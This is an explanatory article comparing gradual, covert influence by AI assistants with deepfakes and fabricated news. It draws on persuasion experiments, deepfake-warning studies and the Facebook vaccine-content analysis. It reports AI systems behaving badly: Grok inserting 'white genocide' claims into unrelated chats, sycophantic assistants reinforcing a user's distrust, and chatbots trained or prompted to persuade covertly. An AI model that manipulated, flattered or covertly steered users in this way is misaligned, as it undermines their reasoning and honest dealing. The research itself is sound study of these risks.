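# Gradual Influence by AI Systems Compared with Fabricated Content: Why Slow Shifts in Belief Are Harder to Detect and Contest

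## The claim that gradual influence is worse than fabrication

A fabrication made with artificial intelligence (AI) is a single piece of content, such as a forged video or an invented news story, that presents something as real when it did not happen. Gradual influence is a shift in someone's beliefs or reasoning that builds up from many small pushes, for instance in a chatbot's answers, and none of the pushes need be false. Since about 2021, some AI researchers, company heads and commentators have argued that gradual influence is the greater danger, mainly because it is harder to detect and contest. Others doubt that it has much effect outside the laboratory.

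Suppose a fake video appears online a week before an election, showing a candidate admitting to taking a bribe. It may do damage, and some viewers will never hear that it is fake. But other people can get a copy of the video. A reporter can ask where and when the scene took place, the candidate can show that she was in another city, and a newspaper can print a correction that gives both the false statement and the true one.

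A voter might ask an AI assistant several hundred questions over a year, on subjects such as rising rents, a hospital strike and his pension. Every sentence in the answers is true, but each answer puts one party's arguments first and gives them a little more space. By the end of the year he no longer supports rent control, and if a friend asked why, he would say that he had read up on it. There is no false sentence to withdraw. A complaint would have to concern the order and weight of points across all those answers, which only he has seen, compared with what an even-handed assistant would have written. He may also have changed his mind because the arguments were good, or because his landlord sold the property.

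### Persuasion, manipulation and covert persuasion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether openly or secretly, fairly or unfairly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, classify it by how it works. They call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to influence people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade their decision-making. Manipulation can bypass reason by working below a person's awareness, or counter reason by stirring up a feeling that the person is aware of but that overrides their better judgement. A guilt-laden plea not to leave a chat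 would counter reason.

A lie is clearly on one side of this line and a balanced briefing on the other, but the voter's assistant is harder to place. It supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, which fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion. But if readers give extra weight to whatever comes first, the ordering exploits a mental shortcut. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) updates the definitions, adding that rational persuasion has transparent goals. An assistant with a hidden political aim would fail that test. The paper also distinguishes nudging, which changes how a person's options are laid out, and putting one side first looks much like nudging. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame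 the client in the same session.

Covert persuasion is a narrower idea that avoids some of this trouble. It is persuasion whose aim the person being persuaded does not know. It may or may not be manipulative, and it can use only honest reasons.

Whether gradual influence is "worse" also depends on which kind of harm is meant. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by getting around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. A company that secretly tried to manipulate its users' political views would have wronged them even if none of their views changed. Most experiments measure whether people's views changed, so they can establish how much effect gradual influence has but not how objectionable the attempt was.

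### Where a lean comes from

A system's lean, the side or option it tends to favour, may have been put there on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the common fear that a company could steer millions of users by changing a chatbot's training or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. Grok's interjections were so crude that people noticed at once. The worry is about a more patient company, whose chatbot would stress some sources and arguments over others without ever changing the subject.

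A lean can also be an unintended by-product of training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described this possibility to the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He imagined the whole world talking to one model, which keeps learning from the world and "just subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it. He found this "much scarier" than the two dangers that most people in AI safety discuss, bad actors using AI and an AI that deliberately seizes power. Some definitions of manipulation exclude such a case because they require intent, but El-Sayed and colleagues' definition can include it because it depends on an output's likely effect on people.

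An assistant's slant may also reflect the user's own views. Models tend to agree with and flatter the people they talk to, a habit researchers call sycophancy. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether some quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading of events. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same account, and the person finds it harder to consider other explanations. Training is also a cause here, but the user's views determine the direction of the slant.

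An AI system's lean could affect a society differently depending on its source. A lean that comes from an instruction or from training pushes all users in the same direction, so it could shift an electorate. Sycophancy pushes each user further in the direction they were already heading. A population survey might then show no change in the average even though individuals had moved far apart.

### The argument and its premises

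The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes made an early version of the argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She noted that canvassing and other brief attempts to change political views seem to have small effects, while friends and partners probably influence people a good deal. She attributed the difference to time, writing that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time", and suggested that AI companions, tutors and assistants could remove the bottleneck. She compared the possible effect to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse whose opinions somebody else controls. It would be enough for people to come to trust the system above other sources and return to it "before the effect wears off", even if no single conversation changed their minds permanently. Barnes was tentative about the argument, and guessed that the problem was about ten times smaller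 than the standard worry about AI systems that pursue their own goals.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much more powerful models, which "could model and influence" people "over months or years", would probably be able to brainwash many or most people into any ideology. He thought a personal agent that had known its user for years would be a dramatically more powerful propaganda tool than TikTok. He was writing about future systems, chiefly in the hands of authoritarian rulers, though he also included AI companies among those who might misuse them. The passage does not compare such an agent with forged videos.

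The virtual reality pioneer Louis Rosenberg (2026) complained that policymakers still think of AI risk in terms of fake articles and deepfake videos. He called these risks genuine "but not nearly as dangerous" as conversational systems that watch how a person reacts and adapt. He argues from how the technology works and offers no measured effects for either. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, worries that such systems "could gradually reshape our worldview over time" by controlling what people see and how it is presented. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, agree that the main risk may not lie in single messages, but they place it in the scale and coordination of machine-written content across networks of accounts. Investigators can at least collect that content, because it is public.

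Taken together, these writers rely on five premises. Each could be true or false whatever the others turn out to be.

1. There is no single statement to refute. Li and colleagues note that an investigator can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, whereas a slow change in someone's confidence, or in their willingness to hear other views, may leave "no equally clear artifact". The premise fails if the lean shows up as a pattern once somebody compares enough replies.
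2. Delivery is private and personal. Lachman points out that the press and watchdog groups often expose false campaigns by seeing them, and that only the user sees a chatbot's reply. An outsider who types in the same question may get a different answer, because the system knows different things about them.
3. The person's own standard of comparison moves. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines drift as "a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline condition", and includes in it changes to how confident people need to be and how they frame a subject. Someone who judges this month's answers by this month's views will find them fair, even if the same answers would have struck them as slanted a year earlier.
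4. Small shifts add up. El-Sayed and colleagues think that long interactions allow persuasion in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments". In *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a survey of the long-run effects of AI use, the entry on ideology has such shifts compounding over many sessions until people's views converge.
5. A few providers reach very many people. Amodei speaks of possible influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users. At that scale a small effect is a lot of people: one percentage point of 100 million users is a million.

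The premises about refutation, privacy and the moving standard would make gradual influence hard to see, but they don't imply that its effects are large. An undetectable influence that changes no one's beliefs is less harmful than a forged video, so the claim depends largely on whether small shifts add up. Li and colleagues think that low visibility is a poor reason to neglect a harm, but they don't treat it as evidence that the harm exists. They argue for studies that follow people over time.

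### How to read an effect

Researchers use a randomised experiment to find out whether an assistant that leans to one side changes voters' minds. They recruit a large number of people and randomly give each one either the leaning assistant or an ordinary one, with the second group serving as the control. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure, and the same news reaches both. If their views differ at the end by more than luck would produce, the assistant is the cause. A single voter cannot run this test on himself, because there is no second copy of him who spent the year with a neutral assistant. Asking him cannot establish whether the assistant changed his mind, and neither can comparing his views in March with his views a year later, because rents, strikes and news all changed in the meantime.

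*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a large British study in which conversations with AI moved people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Other studies use five-point scales. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. A half-point shift therefore counts as a larger effect when nearly everyone gives the same answer than when answers range across the whole scale.

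Velez and colleagues studied persuasion about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They report the same results in several units, which helps readers interpret effects given in SD. One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 SD towards the side that the chatbot argued. That equalled 0.49 points on a five-point scale (so one SD was roughly 1.4 points), or 21 percentage points in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by 0.034 SD, which equalled 0.05 points on the scale, or 1 percentage point in the vote. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 SD takes a person from the middle of the control group to a view more favourable than 64 per cent of it. A shift of 0.034 SD takes them past 51 per cent.

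How many votes an effect of 0.36 SD would change depends on how many people are close to switching between yes and no, so the number could be far lower on a subject where most people have already decided. An effect in SD is also an average, so a very small one may mean that everyone's views shifted slightly, or that a few people's views shifted a lot and the rest didn't change.

### The case against

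Sceptics accept that chatbots can persuade, but doubt that much persuasion happens outside studies that pay people to take part. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and sees more difficulty in getting someone's attention and then changing a view they already hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems now out-argue human experts in studies but denies that this has carried over to the outside world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view more hesitantly, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to a limited set of experiments.

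An assistant already has its user's attention, but only for the user's own purposes. Someone who wants a recipe or a spreadsheet formula gives a chatbot no opening to bring up tax policy, and Velez and colleagues expect that a chatbot that forces the subject will be noticed and lose users. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and either change would make the effort easier to spot. If Velez and colleagues are right, the premises conflict, because influence faint enough to escape notice may be too faint to add up to anything.

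The pushes may also wear off. If each one fades before the next arrives, a thousand have about the same effect as one. People's politics are fairly stable. Barnes cited a figure of about 5 per cent for the share of Americans who switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and suspected that humans had evolved to be hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. Cowen told Altman that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman replied that he hoped Cowen was right. But in the experiment behind *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations changed how people judged breaches of moral norms, and the changes were still there two weeks later, by which time most regular users would have used a chatbot again.

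These objections are strongest when a company secretly instructs its chatbot on one political issue, the case Velez and colleagues tested. They are weaker for sycophancy, where the user raises the subject and likes the answer, so the chatbot does not need to change the topic and the user has little reason to be suspicious. A broad political lean from training would not depend on one particular topic coming up either, although Velez and colleagues expect that a slant across many subjects would give auditors more chances to find it.

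The objections also don't show that forged videos are the bigger problem. Fabricated content has to compete for the same limited attention, and people have to believe it. In an earlier piece, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon judged that AI gives makers of misinformation only a limited advantage. Barnes noted that people have long been able to fake photographs without causing too much harm.

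## What fabricated items do and how they are exposed

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who hoped to unseat Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, made a deepfake video of Ossoff. A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. In this one, Ossoff appears to say that he has just voted to keep the government shut down, and that he wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram" (Express Tribune, 2026). To expose a video like this, somebody has to see it, pick out a claim that is either true or false, check that claim against evidence, and publish a correction.

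### From sighting to correction

Campaign ads are easy to catch at the first step because the campaign pays to have them seen. In 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. That year Donald Trump also circulated an AI-generated picture of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him, and Swift corrected the claim on social media. Calvet-Bademunt, who recounts both cases, found little evidence that such incidents justified that year's fears about AI.

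Other fabrications spread out of public view. Carl Miller, who studies influence operations at the British think tank Demos, expected the more powerful kind to move into private groups and one-to-one chats, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024). A fabrication can also be public without arousing suspicion. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven nonexistent reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of this material. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, whose members had written the stories with its chatbot, ChatGPT. A company can catch its customers' misconduct, but it has less reason to look for a slant in its own chatbot.

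The second step is to isolate a claim, and "did Ossoff say these words?" has a yes-or-no answer. The same is true of a clip in which the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi appeared to predict victory for the prime minister, Narendra Modi. The editor had simply cut out the word "not", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. But the Ossoff video also implies that he is out of touch with farmers, and no fact-checker can rule on that. Some deepfakes make no factual claim. Researchers who analysed a database of political deepfakes found that most were not made to mislead, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*. Some were absurd satire, and many promoted a candidate.

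The evidence for the third step may be an original recording, as with Gandhi, or a denial from someone in a position to know. In March 2022, Volodymyr Zelensky himself dismissed a crude deepfake that showed him telling Ukrainians to surrender. Provenance data, a record stored with a file of the device or program that produced it, can also help, but only if the record was created and has not been removed. Fabrications of private moments are much harder to expose. If a video seems to show a councillor admitting to a bribe in a bar, there may be no original to compare it with, and he would have to prove that a conversation never took place.

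A published correction then has to reach the people who saw the fake, and they have to believe it. Swift had an enormous audience of her own, but a candidate for county office depends on the local paper, which may have closed.

### How well people and software spot a fake

People are poor at spotting deepfakes by eye. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British study in which participants had to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. 21.6 per cent succeeded, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites research in which viewers did no better than chance and overestimated their ability.

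People's accuracy in spotting fabrications varies a good deal with the material. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) notes that groups of people can beat the latest computer models on some videos, and that detection gets worse on a phone screen and when viewers agree with what they hear. People are also much better at judging whether a news story is true than whether footage is real. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay on AI and elections, cites an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at spotting false news, and they more often doubted true news than believed false news.

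Asking a chatbot is unlikely to settle whether an item is fabricated. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. General-purpose chatbots are not specialised detection software, but they are what most voters have to hand. This limitation mattered little in the Swift and Gandhi cases, because somebody knew what had happened and did not need to find a flaw in the image.

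### Effects on opinions and elections

A deepfake can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers do not believe it. Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands a genuine political speech or a deepfake, and questioned them three times within a week. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the real speeches, yet their opinion of both politicians fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. Among the Americans, a second viewing lowered opinion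 further but did not make the words more credible.

The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, and the videos did not change people's broader political beliefs. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi video did not come to view the riot more favorably. The experiment dates from 2021 and used voice actors and slightly faulty images, so a better fake might have a larger effect. The statements were also very out of character, which helped viewers recognize the videos as fake.

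Realism may matter less than expected. An Irish experiment presented invented stories about politicians as audio, video or text alone. The deepfakes could fool people but may have had no advantage over text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) similarly concludes from recent research that deepfakes can mislead, but not necessarily more than a false written story or a real picture out of context.

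Simon and Altay offer several reasons why AI fakes had so little visible effect on the elections of 2023 and 2024:

- A fake has to get attention before it can persuade anyone, and voters already have more messages than they can take in.
- Exposure to false content is concentrated in a small group who go looking for it. The internet already supplies them amply, so extra supply changes little.
- Cheap methods are good enough. A slowed-down clip or an old photograph with a new caption will serve people who want to believe the story.
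- Trust attaches to sources more than to image quality. A blurry phone video from the BBC carries more weight than a flawless one from a stranger, and AI cannot easily forge the BBC's reputation.
- Changing votes is hard by any method. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in US general elections.

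They add that politicians' willingness to lie mattered more than anything AI did. The points about attention and trust apply less well to an assistant that people choose to consult, but the point about votes applies to both assistants and fabricated content.

The evidence from 2024 is limited, however, because American campaigns spent far too little on AI-generated ads in that cycle to test what such ads can do. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting these ads in the midterms as in the 2024 cycle, which puts the 2024 figure at roughly $60,000. The midterms were a better test. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, found that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads and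 that many ads did not disclose their use of AI.

The Republicans then lost badly. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Texas Senate race. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, quotes Republican strategists who said campaigns were still learning to use the technology. In Hungary, the governing party, Fidesz, used AI-made content against its opponents on an unprecedented scale in 2026 and also lost, according to *Hungary's 2026 election*, a study by EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation.

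These results show that AI fakes can't save every campaign, however many it buys, but they don't show that the fakes had no effect. Nobody can observe how the Texas election would have gone without the deepfakes, and Talarico might have won by more. Many of the ads may also have used AI for scenery or satire without fabricating anything a viewer would take as real.

### Viewers who know that a video is fake

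A perfect correction would leave someone who had watched a fake video with the same opinion of the person in it as someone who had never watched it. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether warnings achieve this, using an invented local official, John Carter. In the main version of the experiment, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different man's face. Beforehand, some read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, some read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake, and the rest read no warning. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. The table gives the share of each group who thought Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

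| What participants watched | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession drowned out | 10.4% | – | – |

The specific warning greatly reduced the deepfake's influence, but 47.1 per cent is still more than four times the control group's figure. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining influence, because 44.7 per cent of the 47 people who saw the deepfake after either warning and agreed that it was fake still concluded from it that Carter was guilty. The pattern was similar in a later experiment in which a vegan influencer appears to confess to eating meat. Without a warning, 87.5 per cent believed the confession, compared with 56 per cent with one.

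Each group in the Carter experiment had fewer than 50 people, so the percentages are rough. Clark and Lewandowsky also raise the more serious doubt that participants may have treated the video as part of a story, much as a filmgoer will call a character guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. Carter does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what they learned from the video.

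*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning made viewers less sure of his guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who had not seen the clip did. In one version, a voiceover added that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the voiceover removed only about half of the effect the clip had when it came without a warning and the witness appeared to be a respected doctor.

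Psychologists call this the continued influence effect: false information keeps shaping people's judgements after a clear correction. One explanation is that once the politician is cleared, people no longer know who drove the car. They find this uncomfortable and fall back on the discredited answer. A correction that names the real driver should therefore work better than one that only clears the politician, but often nobody knows who that was.

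People can remember that a video was fake and still think less of the person in it, so forgetting is probably not the main problem. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* reports an experiment with labelled videos of President Biden, in which people correctly recalled 93.8 per cent of the time that a statement had come from a deepfake. In Hameleers's experiment, fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the Pelosi and Buma videos but did not repair either politician's reputation. Simon and Altay describe the same pattern in research on fact-checking generally, where fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible influence on feelings towards a candidate or on voting intentions.

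So fabrications are easier to contest than gradual influence only in that anyone can check whether Ossoff said those words. The advantage is much smaller in restoring voters' earlier opinion of him.

### Real evidence that people dismiss as fake

During the 2024 presidential campaign, people falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a large crowd at an airport, because the crowd did not appear in the reflection on her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) recounts that thousands of people were there, journalists took their own pictures, and the plane stood at an angle to the crowd. Such doubts give an advantage, known as the "liar's dividend", to people with something to hide, who can dismiss genuine evidence of wrongdoing by saying that AI made it.

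The Carter experiment suggests that a false accusation can weaken real evidence. When the researchers falsely labelled the real confession a deepfake, the share who found Carter guilty based on it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. In the vegan experiment, the share fell only from 83.3 to 78.9 per cent. Marquart, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, tested accusations against an authentic video in a study that followed 788 people into a second survey. Calling the video misinformation or disinformation made it less credible, and the effect lasted for three days. People found the milder accusation, misinformation, more believable. Neither accusation changed their views on the policy in the video.

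A politician falsely accused of fakery can answer with the same kind of evidence that exposes a fake, and Harris had plenty of it. A liar stands to gain most from calling a real recording fake when there is little other evidence to support it, as when a whistleblower has only one secret recording.

The dividend also blurs the contrast between sudden and gradual harm. AlgoSoc points to experiments and field studies in which exposure to deepfakes lowered people's trust in genuine news too. Correcting a single video will not restore that trust, because the loss does not depend on any one video. Even well-meant warnings can add to the loss. In the Carter experiment, the general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make viewers any better at recognising the fake, but it made them less willing to rely on the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such reminders at all.

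### Accurate stories that mislead

A story can also mislead without containing anything false. Simon and Altay give the example of far-right politicians who publicise true reports of crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about immigrants in general. Reporters can verify every detail of such a report, but the false conclusion is not in it.

The best measurement of this kind of content comes from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024). The researchers studied whether false posts explained the low uptake of the COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. They measured a story's impact by combining its exposure (how many people saw it) with its persuasive influence (how far seeing it lowered a person's intention to get vaccinated). They estimated persuasive influence from experiments with 18,725 participants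 in total, then used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend the estimates to 13,206 vaccine-related links. The best predictor of a story's influence was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk (VaccineNation, *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*).

Stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines but that fact-checkers had not flagged had 46 times the impact of flagged posts. The flagged posts were more persuasive per view, but far more people saw the unflagged stories. ScienceAlert reports that most of the unflagged stories came from credible mainstream outlets, that people viewed them hundreds of millions of times, and that reports of rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on Facebook.

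Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a flagged post about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after receiving it. A fact-checker can refute the microchip claim, but the article has nothing to retract because the death happened. To put the death in proportion, readers need to know how many millions of people had the vaccine without serious harm and how many people of that age die in any given fortnight anyway. An editor could add those figures, but the headline will already have reached people who will never open the article.

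The ratio of 46 concerns predicted intentions, and some people who say they won't get vaccinated do so later. It also comes from a period when fact-checkers were flagging false posts on Facebook. If flagging reduced views of those posts, it accounts for part of the ratio, and the falsehoods might have done much more harm without it. The study is therefore not a reason to stop policing fabrications.

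Journalists wrote the influential stories in this study, so it contains no direct evidence about AI. It does establish that accurate content can shift a population more than false content does, and the argument for gradual influence depends on this. Anyone who checked an AI assistant only for false statements could miss most of its influence. The Facebook stories were public, so the researchers could collect them, test them on volunteers and count their views. Multiplying exposure by effect gives a total for a whole population, but it cannot show whether the tenth story moves a reader as much as the first. To make the same calculation for an assistant, researchers would need to know how many slanted answers people read, which they could learn only from the company's logs, and how far a typical conversation moves someone, which they can measure by experiment.

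## How one conversation changes a belief

Most of what researchers know about how much a chatbot can change people's beliefs comes from one kind of experiment. They pay participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree with a political statement, such as that the government should build more nuclear power stations. Each participant then exchanges text messages for a few minutes with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and rates it again. A control group also rates the statement twice, but in between discusses something neutral or has no conversation. If both groups start with the same average rating, and the first group finishes at 60 and the control group at 50, the conversation had an effect of 10 points.

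*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation ran to seven turns and nine minutes. The conversations shifted people's views by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed with the statement under discussion beforehand.

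Much of this effect did not depend on conversation. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved people by about 3 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but a smaller experiment can easily miss a gain of 3 points.

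### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People have firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature*. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. The chatbots moved opposition voters there by about 10 points, which Rand called "a shockingly large effect".

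The biggest shift came among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. Both findings suggest that a conversation changes beliefs most when someone has heard few of the arguments before. That can't fully explain the results from Canada and Poland, where voters were choosing a national leader and must have already heard many of the arguments.

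Waldron notes that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of advertisements that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. Those advertisements had different audiences in different years, so the comparison is loose. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The share in favour was 13.5 percentage points higher than in the control group after a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, and 20.3 points higher after a conversation with a chatbot. On the minimum wage, a technical fault stopped the video from playing, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. On that basis, the chatbots moved 13.6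 per cent of people and the video 5.9 per cent.

A second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models that were new at the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Every model in the first experiment had a larger effect than the advertisement. The two experiments covered seven models and 19,145 people.

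But the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while a typical participant in the chatbot group read more than 600 words and typed 68. The extra time may explain part of the chatbots' advantage. Campaigns struggle to get that much of a voter's time, and a voter who will spend several minutes discussing the minimum wage with a chatbot is already unusual.

### Size, training, instructions and personal data

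Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied four things that might make a model more persuasive, starting with its size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that, 3.5 points, though they were probably the same size and differed only in the later stages of their training. The researchers could not tell which change in OpenAI's training was responsible. A company could evidently make its chatbot a good deal more persuasive with one update, perhaps without meaning to.

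Hackenburg and colleagues report that training chatbots to persuade raised their persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. For each answer, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so the method is not confined to large companies. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models that already had extensive training. Teaching open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations did not help significantly.

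The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6, a gain of 27 per cent. Two techniques that campaigners regard well did worse than the basic prompt. One was moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's own experience and listens without judging.

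Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. This counts against the popular idea that AI persuades people by finding the argument each person is most vulnerable to. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that someone has used for years, which is the case that worries Amodei. The models in this experiment had at most the participant's starting opinion, a written explanation of it, and nine facts such as age, gender and party. They had no record of which arguments had worked on that person before.

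Combining the most effective settings would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1.

### More claims, more persuasion

The settings that made models more persuasive also increased what Hackenburg and colleagues call information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

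That is a correlation, and conversations with more claims will usually differ in other ways. A contest between AI and people provides better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which participants talked with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They could prepare in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

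The models were more persuasive than every human group. They moved people by about 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 human persuaders did better than that. Some of the debaters narrowed the gap, but didn't close it, on a second attempt with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments.

The researchers then limited the AI's messages to about the length of a debater's and made participants wait about as long for each one.

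| Persuader | Words per message | Wait for a reply | Effect relative to unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |

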